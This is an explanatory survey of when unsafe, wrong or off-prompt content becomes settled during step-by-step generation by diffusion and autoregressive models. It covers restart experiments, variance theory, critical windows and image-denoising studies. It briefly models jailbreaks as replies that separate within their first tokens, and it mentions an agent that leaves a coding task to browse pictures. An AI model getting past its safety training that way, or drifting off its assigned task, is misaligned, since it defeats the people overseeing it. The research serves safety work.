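# When unwanted content is settled during step-by-step generation by AI models

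## How images and text are generated in steps, and what it means for content to be settled

Generative AI models build images and text in many small steps. An image model usually starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time. A language model usually adds one short piece of text after another. Each step narrows the range of finished outputs that can still follow, and at some point an unsafe picture, a dangerous instruction or a wrong answer becomes almost certain. The timing matters for safety because a check at the very start may find nothing. If a check rejects the finished output, the computing work that produced it is wasted, and where users read text as it appears, the check may come after the harm.

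### Images from noise

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) describes the method. Training adds random noise ε of strength σ to a clean image x₀, giving x = x₀ + σε, and the network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. Generation starts from pure noise and proceeds in denoising steps. In each step, the network estimates the clean image, and the sampler (the procedure that carries out the steps) moves the current image a short way towards that estimate and lowers σ. Progress is the share of generation completed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The noise level falls as progress rises, but samplers seldom lower it evenly, so a noise level does not translate directly into progress.

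The guess at each step is a whole image, called the running estimate. Newer "flow" models such as FLUX and Qwen-Image also produce one. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (Duan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) writes the noisy state as x = (1 − σ)x₀ + σε, with σ falling from 1 to 0, and computes the estimate as x − σv, where v is the direction that the network outputs. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) explains that early estimates look blurry because each one approximates the average of all the final images that can still follow from the current state. If half of those images show a horse and half show a truck, the estimate is a blurry mix of the two.

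The text prompt influences every step. In the usual method, classifier-free guidance, the network runs once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference between the two outputs: v = v_with + (g − 1)(v_with − v_without). At g = 1 the sampler follows the prompted direction, v_with, and a larger g strengthens the prompt's influence.

### Text one token at a time

An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each a word or a fragment of a word. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from everything written so far, the software draws one, and the cycle repeats. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a greater chance.

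The model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, conclude that a chat model that answers directly must settle whether to refuse before its response begins, because its first words are already "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure, I can". A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer, and its refusal can form anywhere in that text.

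In a chat model, the prompt settles only the probabilities of the opening words, and the model still has to sample the words themselves. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran harmful prompts five times each through four small open models at temperature 1.0, and an AI judge labelled the responses. Depending on the model, 12.6 to 23.6 percent of prompts received different labels across the five runs. Even with greedy decoding, 4.9 to 12 percent did, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in graphics processors and to inconsistency in the judge.

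### Text from masked positions

Diffusion language models generate text by denoising, starting from a row of masked positions. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which, at each denoising step, the network predicts a token for every position at once, and the software writes some of those predictions into the text and leaves the other positions masked. Autoregressive models produce tokens in the order they are read, whereas a diffusion language model can produce the end of a sentence before its beginning. For diffusion language models, "early" can therefore mean early in the process or early in the text.

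In LLaDA and Dream, the two model families that Wang and colleagues study, a token normally stays once it is written. But Google DeepMind says on its *Gemini Diffusion* page that the model can correct errors during generation. If a model can overwrite its own text, a harmful word that appears at progress 0.3 may be replaced before the end.

Companies have released some of these models. NVIDIA's model card *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) describes an open-weight Google DeepMind model that generates blocks of 256 tokens in parallel. The Decoder's article *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that the startup Inception released Mercury 2 in early 2026 and calls it the first diffusion-based reasoning model.

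### Which outcomes count as unwanted

Unwanted content includes unsafe images and text, wrong answers, and images that ignore the prompt, such as one showing five bananas when the user asked for four. It also includes the training pictures that image models sometimes reproduce, which Georgiev and colleagues connect to privacy violations and copyright. Refusing a harmless request counts too, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on any test made only of harmful prompts.

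A mathematical answer is right or wrong, but whether a response is "unsafe" depends on a judge, usually another language model. Two judges that Larsen compared agreed on 89.1 percent of responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict changed at least once on 27.3 percent of prompts under one judge and 32 percent under the other. Verdicts were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, 89.3 percent of which had no dependable verdict, while all 15 prompts about self-harm had one. Some of the apparent instability during generation probably arises because "unsafe" has no sharp boundary.

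### Outcome probability and the four moments

In a restart experiment, a researcher pauses a half-finished generation, finishes it many times with fresh randomness, and counts how often the result is unsafe. This estimates the outcome probability, the chance that finishing from that state yields the outcome in question. Khilar calls this probability the "committor", a term from the study of rare transitions in chemistry and physics. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) start from finished outputs instead. They add noise to an image or cut off the end of a text, regenerate the missing part, and check whether a feature of the original returns. The feature can be whether the output is safe or whether it is correct, and their framework covers both diffusion and autoregressive models.

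Restarts take a lot of compute, but estimates from only a few are noisy. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n restarts, so at p = 0.5 it is about 0.14 with 12 restarts and 0.016 with 1,000. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that curves that looked jagged with 20 samples per position became smooth with 1,000, except at a few points where the probabilities really did jump.

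Four properties of an outcome are easy to confuse:

- It is *predictable* when a classifier can foretell it from the current state.
- It is *fixed* when restarts nearly always give the same result. The commitment point is the first step after which the outcome probability stays near 0 or 1.
- It is *steerable* while a small intervention can still change it.
- It is *visible* when a reader or viewer can see it in the output.

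In an invented example, a language model answers a borderline request in five steps, and the answer turns out to be unsafe. The word that reveals this appears only at step 5. At each earlier step, an engineer measures the probability of an unsafe answer, changes one word by hand, and measures the probability again.

| Step | Progress | Outcome probability | After a one-word edit | State of the outcome |
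|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | open, steerable |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 | open, steerable |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.20 | predictable, steerable |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.45 | predictable, fixed, steerable |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | none possible | visible |

At step 2, even a perfect classifier would predict a safe answer, and in this example it would be wrong, because the draw that matters has not yet happened. One step later, it would predict an unsafe answer and be right nine times in ten. This change happens in a critical window, a short stretch of steps in which the probability of an outcome changes sharply.

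The outcome probability at any step equals the average of the values it can take one step later, so if it rises in one run, it must fall in other runs from the same state. If it can only move from 0.35 to 0.90 or 0.05, it rises in about 35 runs in 100 and falls in the other 65. Going back to step 2 and drawing again would therefore usually have produced a safe answer.

The outcome is fixed at step 4 if "nearly always" means 95 percent, and at step 3 if it means 90 percent. Published thresholds vary similarly. Khilar counts an image as decided at a given noise level when at least 11 of 12 restarts agree with its final result, both at that level and at every lower one. A state with an outcome probability of 0.90 would pass a single such test about two times in three, so chance alone can shift the measured commitment point by a step.

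Step 4 can be both fixed and steerable because restarts sample only the continuations that the model tends to produce, while the engineer's edit inserts a word that the model would rarely have chosen.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how long before writing an answer a language model settles on it. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple arithmetic questions, with the yes-or-no verdict at the end of the response, and computed at every token how the model's probability was divided between the two answers. They define commitment without restarting generation, as the first point at which the eventual answer holds about 88 percent of that probability and after which it never loses the lead. On average, this came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was visible. It also happened on questions the model got wrong, so the measure tracks which answer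 is coming, not whether it is correct. Altering the model's internal activations shifted its preference but did not reliably change the written answer, so whether the answer can be steered has to be tested separately.

A warning sign can also appear during generation without reaching the text. Wang and colleagues looked for refusal words among the intermediate predictions of diffusion language models. These words appeared in the predictions for 98 percent of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96 percent of Dream's, but the software wrote them into the text of only 4.1 percent and 2 percent, respectively.

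### Why an average over many prompts misleads

For most prompts, chance during generation has little or no effect on the outcome. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through each model 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, the verdict varied between runs for 18 to 28 percent of prompts. The rest got the same verdict all 20 times, which suggests that the outcome probability was already near 0 or 1 before the first token.

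Averaging over prompts hides sudden jumps in the outcome probability, which here is the chance of an unsafe answer. Suppose that, of 100 prompts, 70 always lead to a refusal and 20 always lead to an unsafe answer. The other 10 start at an outcome probability of 0.5 and jump midway, five to 0 and five to 1. The average outcome probability is then 0.25 at both the start and the end. The average chance that a restart reproduces the original result rises only from 0.95 to 1.00. If the ten jumps happen at different steps, this average rises gradually, even though no individual prompt changes gradually.

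Real data have the same mixture. Li and colleagues cut off models' responses to problems from the MATH benchmark at successive points and regenerated the rest 100 times from each point. The chance of reaching the same answer again jumped by more than 0.5 in 42.2 percent of generations from a Llama model, 30.2 percent from a Phi model and 16.6 percent from a Qwen model.

Yamaguchi and colleagues separate the two groups directly. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If one chain leads only to refusals and another only to full compliance, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 given the prompt alone and 0 once the chain is known. All four models had some prompts close to this pattern and others whose scores never varied. To find where refusal takes shape, they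 kept only prompts of the first kind. That choice is sensible, but the result describes those prompts, not harmful requests in general.

### When the sampler adds no fresh randomness

Restarts are useless with some image samplers. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) writes each denoising step as the sum of the predicted clean image, a share of the noise that the network has detected, and fresh random noise. If the fresh noise is set to zero, the sampler is deterministic, and the whole image depends only on the prompt and the starting noise, which is generated from a number called the seed. Restarting from any state in a run then gives the same picture, so the outcome probability is 0 or 1 from progress 0 onwards. Greedy decoding of text is also deterministic, and Zhang and colleagues point out that rerunning it from a partial answer proves nothing about early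 commitment.

A definition of "settled at step t" therefore has to put some variation back. One option is to add fresh noise to a finished image and denoise it again. Li and Chen do this in *Critical windows* (2024) with pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and their results suggest that the model settles a car's size and background before its colour. In *Keystone* (2026), Fan, Cheng and colleagues give six copies of a half-finished image different noise at one step and identical noise afterwards, so any difference between the final images must come from that step.

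Researchers can also keep the deterministic sampler and change the starting noise. Duan and colleagues split that noise into a coarse part, the averages over small blocks, and a fine remainder. When they redrew the fine part, the early running estimates had a similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 to those of the original run, where 1 is identical. When they redrew the coarse part, the similarity was within 0.04 of zero and the original composition was gone.

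The results of these methods are not interchangeable. Khilar explains that deterministic and random samplers built on a perfect network produce the same overall distribution of images but connect early states to late ones differently. A commitment point measured with a random sampler describes that sampler, so applying it to a service that uses a deterministic one requires further argument.

Each kind of evidence addresses a different part of the problem. Mathematical theory can show that sharp changes must occur, given assumptions about the data. Restart experiments show when an outcome is fixed. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, show when the outcome can be predicted, but not whether the model uses the information they detect. Forcing changes to early content tests whether the outcome can be steered. Detectors that run during generation show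 how much unwanted content a system can catch in time, and with how many false alarms.

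## Mathematical theory of when a feature is decided

The outcome probability always equals the average of the values it can take one step later, so it is a martingale. This property fixes in advance the total amount to be settled in a run and provides a way to measure how much of it each step settles.

### How much each step settles

Let q₀ be the probability of the outcome before the first step, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be its probability after each step. At the end, this probability is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. It ends at 1 with probability q₀, so its expected squared distance from the starting value is q₀(1 − q₀)² + (1 − q₀)q₀², which simplifies to q₀(1 − q₀).

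That distance is the sum of the changes at the individual steps. Squaring the sum produces squared changes and products of changes at different steps. The products average to zero, because the expected change at each step is zero whatever happened earlier. Only the squared changes remain:

E[(q₁ − q₀)² + (q₂ − q₁)² + …] = q₀(1 − q₀)

Suppose a prompt leads to an unsafe answer with probability 0.30. The variance of the outcome is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Suppose one step moves the probability to 0.90 with chance 0.25 and to 0.10 with chance 0.75. The expected squared change is 0.25 × 0.60² + 0.75 × 0.20² = 0.12, so this step resolves 57 percent of the variance. Later steps resolve the remaining 0.09.

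The total is largest, 0.25, when q₀ is 0.5. It is only about 0.01 when q₀ is 0.01, and it is zero for a deterministic sampler. A change of 0.5 or more has a square of at least 0.25, so a run contains on average at most one such jump. But the identity can hold without any jumps. The 0.21 could come from a hundred equal steps, each moving the probability by about 0.05.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, apply the same principle to a different quantity. At each token they subtract the model's predicted probabilities from the token drawn, and they add up these errors over the text. The expected squared size of the total equals the sum of the expected squared errors at each step. This measure tracks how unpredictable the wording is. It cannot replace the outcome probability, because a surprising synonym adds to it without changing how safe the answer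 is.

### Generation as the recovery of lost information

Whether the change is sudden or gradual depends on the outputs and the sampler. Li and colleagues analyse this by starting with a finished output and removing information in many small steps, such as one token at a time, as in their noise-and-regenerate method. Each version depends only on the previous one. Generation reverses these steps, restoring some of the lost information at each one. Their proof uses no other property of the sampler, so it applies to both diffusion and autoregressive models.

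The theory treats the outputs as a mixture of groups, such as safe and unsafe answers, and measures how well the groups can still be told apart after a given amount of degradation. It uses the total variation distance, TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If a single sample is equally likely to come from P or Q, an observer can identify its source with probability at most (1 + TV)/2, which is 55 percent at a distance of 0.1.

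The theorem involves a group A inside a larger group B, and the set C of all outputs outside B. For example, A could be pictures of brown cats, B pictures of all cats, and C everything else. Write A_t, B_t and C_t for the same groups after degradation t, which falls as progress rises. For a chosen error ε:

- T_end is the smallest t at which TV(A_t, B_t) ≤ ε. From this level upwards, the noise hides the cat's colour.
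- T_start is the largest t at which TV(B_t, C_t) ≥ 1 − ε². At this level, the noise does not yet hide that the picture shows a cat.

Now degrade pictures of brown cats to a level t between T_end and T_start, and let the full model finish them. Call the resulting distribution R(A_t). Theorem 2 of Li and colleagues is that the results are close to a random selection of cats of all colours:

TV(R(A_t), B) ≤ ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2)

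W is the share of all outputs outside B divided by the share inside B. With ε = 0.1 and W = 1, the distance is at most 0.17. At these levels, the output is set to be a cat, but the cat's colour can still vary.

A critical window is the part of generation in which the model goes from producing the larger group to producing only the smaller one. It begins at T_before, the smallest t at which A_t and B_t are within ε of each other while B_t is still distinct from the rest. It ends at T_after, the largest t at which A_t is distinct from everything else, at a distance of at least 1 − ε².

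### Why the theorem holds

The proof splits the distance into two parts:

TV(R(A_t), B) ≤ TV(R(A_t), R(B_t)) + TV(R(B_t), B)

The first part compares two sets of degraded pictures that go through the same finishing procedure. Applying the same random procedure to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them, so this part is at most TV(A_t, B_t), which is at most ε because t is at or above T_end.

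For the second part, imagine a sampler that can produce only cats. If it finished the degraded cats, it would reproduce the distribution B exactly. The full model differs from it only because it gives some probability to the degraded picture having come from outside B. The second part is therefore at most the average of that probability. Bayes' rule limits the average to

max(1, W) × E[C_t/(B_t + C_t)] ≤ max(1, W) × ½√(1 − TV(B_t, C_t)²)

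Because t is at or below T_start, the distance inside the square root is at least 1 − ε², so the square root is at most √2 ε. The second part is then at most max(1, W) × ε/√2. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Li and Chen had proved a similar result for image diffusion in *Critical windows*, but they had to assume that each group forms a single well-behaved peak, and their error grew with the number of dimensions. The later theorem removes both limitations.

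### Two worked examples

The first example has two equally common groups of images, each a Gaussian cloud of variance 1, centred at μ and −μ. Noise time t multiplies the image by e^(−t) and adds noise of variance 1 − e^(−2t). The clouds keep their width while their centres move together, so they lie 2|μ|e^(−t) standard deviations apart. Li and colleagues place the window between these edges:

- T_before = ln|μ| + ln 2 + ln(1/ε)
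- T_after = ln|μ| − ln ln(1/(2ε²))

With ε = 0.1, the window runs from ln|μ| + 3.00 down to ln|μ| − 1.36 as generation proceeds. The clouds are 0.1 standard deviations apart at the start of the window and 7.8 at the end. The number of pixels affects the window only through |μ|, which shifts the window without changing its width. The end of the window is also conservative, since an inequality in the proof already holds at ln|μ| − 0.68.

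In the second example, a diffusion language model can produce only two strings, which are equally likely and differ in 100 positions. Degradation masks each position independently with probability t. The outcome probability is 0.5 while all 100 differing positions are masked, and becomes 0 or 1 once any of them is revealed.

The chance that all 100 differing places are still masked is t¹⁰⁰. With ε = 0.1, the window opens when this chance is 0.9 and closes when it is 0.01. These values give t = 0.9989 and t = 0.955, so the choice is made when between about 0.1 and 4.5 percent of positions have been revealed. The window would close at about 0.5 percent if the strings differed in 1,000 places, and would run from 10 to 99 percent if they differed in only one. An answer that is dangerous because of one number or one chemical name is close to the single-place case, so this theory gives no narrow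 window for it.

### Replies that separate in their first tokens

Li and colleagues also give a stylised model of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around an AI model's safety training. In this model, safe replies open with a refusal and harmful ones do not, so the two groups almost stop overlapping within the first k tokens, which are the critical window. The same model also applies to an agent that stops coding and starts browsing pictures of Yellowstone, but in that case the groups separate in the middle of the text.

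They derive the remedy of training on corrections (texts that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal). After such training, some safe replies also begin harmfully.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 percent of replies to a prompt are harmful, and a compliant opening begins 90 percent of harmful replies but only 0.1 percent of safe ones. After that opening, the probability of a harmful reply is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0009), or 0.99. If training raises the share of safe replies with that opening to 10 percent and changes nothing else, the probability falls to 0.50, and later tokens can still change the outcome.

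Some choices in text are less abrupt. In another of their examples, a strong and a weak problem solver each take a long series of steps. The strong one steps in the right direction with probability 0.5 + Δ, and the weak one does so with probability 0.5 − Δ. No single step is enough to tell which solver is at work. The window's length in steps is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ makes it four times as long.

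### The account from statistical physics

Physicists had already described the same phenomenon as a phase transition, like the one in which a cooling magnet acquires a direction. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) analyze a data set of two points, −1 and +1. The noisy state is the clean value multiplied by θ, plus noise, and θ rises from 0 to 1 during generation. The state is pulled as if downhill on a landscape that at first has a single valley, with its lowest point at 0. When θ reaches √(√2 − 1), about 0.64, that point becomes a ridge between two valleys, and the state rolls into one of them.

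The choice in Raya and Ambrogioni's example is less sharp than they claim. They say it depends almost entirely on the noise near this critical point, because earlier noise fades as the state falls back towards 0 and later noise cannot move the state out of its valley. But by the variance identity, the middle 80 percent of the choice is spread over the stretch in which θ rises from about 0.31 to 0.88, and a sharp transition would need many dimensions.

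Their experiments support the claim that the earliest steps matter little. As they started generation later on several image data sets, quality held roughly steady up to a threshold and then dropped sharply. They also replaced the early steps with a single draw from a Gaussian distribution. For small pictures of faces made in ten steps, this cut the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, from 26.79 to 11.05.

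Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, derive a formula for high-dimensional data with two distinct classes. They call the transition "speciation", by analogy with evolution. Let Λ be the variance of the data in the direction in which they vary most, which here is the direction that separates the classes. At noise time t, the variance in that direction is

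Λe^(−2t) + (1 − e^(−2t))

The first term comes from the difference between the classes and the second from the added noise. The noise hides the class once the second term matches the first. When Λ is large this happens at Λe^(−2t) ≈ 1, which gives the speciation time:

t_S = ½ ln Λ

Biroli and colleagues reach the same formula by expanding the distribution of strongly noised images and finding where its single peak becomes unstable. For the two Gaussian clouds above, Λ is about |μ|², so the speciation time is ln|μ|. This time lies inside the window found by Li and colleagues, who used neither argument.

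To test the formula, Biroli and colleagues paused generation, finished each image twice with independent noise, and measured how often the two copies ended in the same class. If a paused image has probability q of ending in one of two classes, its copies agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², or 1 − 2q(1 − q). The average agreement therefore measures how much of the variance in the outcome remains unresolved. For two balanced Gaussian clouds, it rises from 0.5 to 1 during generation and is about 0.775 at the speciation time, when 55 percent of the variance has been resolved.

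They repeated the test with networks trained on two-class subsets of five image data sets. Λ ranged from 3.05 to 60.52 and the predicted speciation times from 0.56 to 2.05. When they divided time by the predicted speciation time, the five curves nearly coincided. Two of the data sets both contain pandas and seashores, one at 16 pixels a side and the other at 32. The larger images have four times as many pixels and about four times the leading variance, which raises the speciation time from 0.56 to 1.25. The model therefore settles the class at a higher noise level for the larger images.

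At the longest of these times, 2.05, the sampler's state contains the image at 13 percent of its strength, plus noise at almost full strength. The state would look like static, but the class is about half settled.

The formula depends only on the distribution of noised images, so it also holds for deterministic samplers. In these samplers, the starting noise determines the class of each run, and the speciation time is when runs of the two classes separate.

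Biroli and colleagues find a second transition, "collapse", after which a run moves toward one particular training image. This is relevant to models that reproduce their training data. Their theory assumes that the network has learned the training set perfectly. Under that assumption, the number of training images needed to avoid collapse would grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. Real networks learn a smoother approximation, which makes copying less common, so the predicted collapse time does not apply directly to them.

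#### Extensions from 2026

*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) extends the theory to discrete data. In its model, noise flips each of N binary values with a small probability at every step, and β sets the rate. The speciation time is ln Λ/(2β) steps, where Λ is the leading variance. On a noise schedule matched to the continuous case, it is ¼ ln Λ, so it still grows with the logarithm of Λ.

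They also allow classes of unequal size. If one class makes up a share η of the data, Λ is proportional to η(1 − η), so a rarer class gives a later transition in generation. However, the speciation time given by the formula does not always fall at the same stage of the choice. In their simulations, the two copies agreed at that time with probability 0.770 for equal classes and 0.967 for a 90:10 split. By the variance identity, just over half of the choice had been made in the first case and about four fifths in the second.

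Sarkar (2026), in *Score Shocks*, examines the "score", the direction in which the probability of a noisy image rises fastest. Diffusion models learn the score and follow it. For two equal groups centred at a and −a on a line, with total variance σ² after noising, it is

s(x) = −x/σ² + (a/σ²) tanh(ax/σ²)

The first term pulls the state towards the midpoint, and the second pushes it towards the nearer group. The tanh factor equals the probability of ending in the right-hand group minus the probability of ending in the left-hand one. At the midpoint, the push overtakes the pull when σ falls below a, which agrees with the criterion of Biroli and colleagues. Sarkar proves that such a tanh layer separates any two competing groups, Gaussian or not, and that errors in the learned score grow exponentially across it. A small error near the boundary can therefore send a run to the wrong group.

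### Why features settle in sequence

Each feature of a picture can have its own window. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen arrange groups of images in a tree. The trunk contains all images, the first branches might separate cats from dogs, and smaller branches separate brown cats from white ones. For Gaussian groups, they prove that a run passes through a series of noise levels and has settled on one more branch by the time it reaches each one.

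The window in which the choice between two groups is settled lies near the logarithm of the distance between them. Generation starts at high noise, so choices between the most distant groups settle first. If cats and dogs are ten times as far apart as brown and white cats, the choice between cat and dog settles ln 10, or about 2.3 units of noise time, before the choice between brown and white.

Sclocchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, reach a similar conclusion for data generated by a grammar. A few high-level symbols expand into lower-level ones by fixed rules, as a sentence expands into phrases and words. The researchers denoise this data with an exact algorithm, find a sharp transition for the top-level class, and predict its position with an approximation from physics. The prediction is accurate but not proven,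 unlike Li and Chen's results.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a related test on real images, in which 344 pictures were each noised and denoised 128 times. The resulting changes were correlated across the whole image when noising ran to 0.6 to 0.7 of its full time, which is where the class changes. With evenly spaced steps, that would be 0.3 to 0.4 of the way through generation.

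The order in which features are decided depends on the generation process as well as the data. Li and colleagues show that features can be decided in any order, depending on the order in which positions are masked. Text also allows longer sequences of decisions, because an autoregressive model can settle a new feature at every token, whereas the number of separate windows in Li and colleagues' Gaussian examples hardly grows with image size. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (Lu and Tang, 2026) adds a rotation to the noising process that leaves its end state unchanged. A suitable rotation makes speciation faster without changing the collapse time.

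### Where the theory stops

Li and colleagues first described their theory as making no assumptions about the distribution, then changed this to "very few" in the published version. Any set of outputs can be divided into safe and unsafe, but the theorem takes that division as given, and a different division can move the window. An unreliable judge may put some outputs in the wrong group.

The guarantee is weaker for rare groups. If 1 answer in 100 is unsafe and B is the unsafe group, W is 99. With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 7, which is useless because the distance can never exceed 1. A meaningful bound requires a far smaller ε, so the unsafe drafts must be almost perfectly distinguishable from the safe ones.

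The theorem also guarantees no window when T_end exceeds T_start, because no level t then satisfies both conditions. This happens easily when features have similar scales. If the two-cloud edges at ε = 0.1 are a guide, cats would have to differ from other subjects about 78 times as much as they differ among themselves for the theorem to guarantee a window. Windows may well exist at smaller ratios, but this bound does not prove that they do.

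A "narrow" window can still take up most of the process. The guaranteed window for two clouds is 4.36 units long, which would fill 86 percent of the 5.05 units for which Biroli and colleagues ran their noising process. In the exact calculation for two clouds, the middle 80 percent of the choice takes only about 1.7 units.

The theorem identifies a window but does not prove that intervening there would work. For the two clouds, whether it would work can be calculated. Suppose a run is at the centre of the unsafe cloud and an engineer pushes it one standard deviation towards the safe one.

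| Noise time | Share of the choice already made | Chance of a safe result before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln\|μ\| + 3.00 | under 1% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| ln\|μ\| + 1.10 | 10% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| ln\|μ\| | 55% | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| ln\|μ\| − 0.61 | 90% | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| ln\|μ\| − 1.36 | over 99% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The push has the most effect near the middle of the window. A push applied earlier largely fades, and one applied later is too small to matter. In the masked strings, by contrast, writing a single distinguishing token at the first step decides the whole string, because the token stays in place. An early intervention can therefore be weak in one kind of generation and decisive in another, even when both have a critical window.

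## When the content of an image is settled during denoising

By most measurements, large text-to-image models settle an image's subject and layout within about the first fifth of denoising. Smaller features can remain unsettled for much longer. The exact figure depends on whether a test measures when a feature is predictable, fixed, steerable or visible.

### Restarting and adding noise again

Georgiev and colleagues studied a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They restarted the model from stored intermediate states. For one picture of a horse, the share of restarts that a classifier labelled as horses rose steeply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000 (pure noise) to 0. The class therefore settled between progress 0.35 and 0.50. They found similarly rapid rises in Stable Diffusion v2, a large text-to-image model.

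They also estimated which training pictures pushed each step towards the final image and which pushed it away from that image. Around step 575, horses began to appear in the pictures with the strongest positive influence. By about step 500, the pictures with the strongest negative influence showed horses too, probably because the steps were by then settling which horse the image would show.

In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen added noise to car pictures and then denoised them, using 250 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 500 denoising steps. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to sort the cars by background, size and colour. Agreement with the original background fell by 25 percent as the added noise increased from the level of step 480 to the level of step 490. Agreement on size fell by 15 percent between steps 470 and 490, and agreement on colour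 fell less sharply between steps 450 and 470. Step 500 is pure noise, so all three changes lie between progress 0.02 and 0.10. The prompt asked for an empty street and a bright car, so background and colour were left less to chance than usual.

In a second test, on fairness, Li and Chen generated 200 portraits of a "laboratory technician" in 100 steps and repeated the procedure. When they added noise back to step 80, over 80 percent of the portraits kept their apparent gender, compared with roughly 50 percent at step 84. Two unrelated portraits would match about half the time if men and women were equally common, so the state at step 84 (progress 0.16) contained almost no information about gender. By the variance formula for two balanced classes, 80 percent agreement means that about 60 percent of the choice has been made, so the four steps from 84 to 80 settled most of it. Li and Chen suggest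 that developers could intervene during these steps to make the portraits more diverse.

Li and Chen expect their test to give a later settling time than restarts do, because the added noise can itself change a feature. With a perfect network and a matching random sampler, the difference should disappear on average, since noised images and half-finished images then have the same distribution. Their test also has the practical advantage of not needing a record of how the image was made.

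### Reading the running estimate

Scoring the running estimate is much cheaper than restarting, because the network produces the estimate anyway. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, write it as

x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t ε̂)/α_t ≈ E[x₀ | x_t, prompt]

Here x_t is the noisy state, α_t is the strength of the image in it, σ_t is the strength of the noise, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise. If the estimate were exact, the subtraction would recover the final image. Early in denoising, the subtraction gives only the average of the possible final images.

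In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) computed this estimate at every step and used CLIP to compare it with the prompt. The similarity climbed steeply during the first 10 to 20 percent of denoising and then levelled off. The curve bent at 11 percent for SD3.5-Large (about step 6 of 50), 21 percent for FLUX.2-dev (about step 11) and 14 percent for Qwen-Image-2512 (about step 7). At the bend, the estimates already showed the main layout.

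Yu and Lu define the bend as the point of greatest curvature, |s″|/(1 + s′²)^(3/2), where s is a smooth curve fitted to the similarity averaged over prompts. This point depends on the scale of the vertical axis, so multiplying every similarity score by ten could move it. Because the curve is an average, some pictures may settle well before or after the bend.

Because the estimate is blurred, a classifier may detect content only some time after it has been settled. Suppose every possible ending contains a knife, but the knife is equally likely to appear in any of ten separate places. The knife is already certain, yet the estimate shows ten knives at a tenth of their normal contrast, and a classifier may detect none of them. A classifier can also detect content before it is settled. If 70 percent of the endings show a horse, the estimate may look enough like a horse for CLIP to detect one,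 although 30 percent of restarts would produce something else.

CAST trains image models by trial and error. Yu and Lu added random variation only before the bend, in two consecutive steps per run, and rewarded the model for the details it got right. FLUX.2-dev's score for drawing the right number of objects rose from 66.2 to 70.9. This is weak evidence that object counts are not yet settled in those steps. It does not show that the timing caused the improvement, because the main rival method trained on the same steps.

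### Features inside the network

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found traces of the layout before the running estimate showed anything recognisable. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the start, middle and end of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion v1.4. These networks re-express the model's activations as a few active features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The researchers linked each feature to the objects that tended to appear where it was active. For 5,000 new prompts, they then predicted which part of the final picture each named object would fill.

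The score is the area shared by the predicted and actual regions, divided by the total area the two cover together. It was about 0.26 at the first step and had levelled off by the middle of the run. A guess that put every object in the centre would also score above zero, so 0.26 does not mean that a quarter of the layout was known. The sampler was deterministic, so the layout was already determined, and the result shows that the network extracts part of it in its first pass.

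Tinaz and colleagues then changed the features during different stages of generation. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and to give whole pictures a new style, such as cartoon.

| Progress | Confining an object to one quarter | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | works, but needs a strong push | rearranges the picture without adding the style |
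| 0.4 to 0.8 | fails and distorts the picture | works and keeps the layout |
| 0.8 to 1 | changes only local details | changes only texture |

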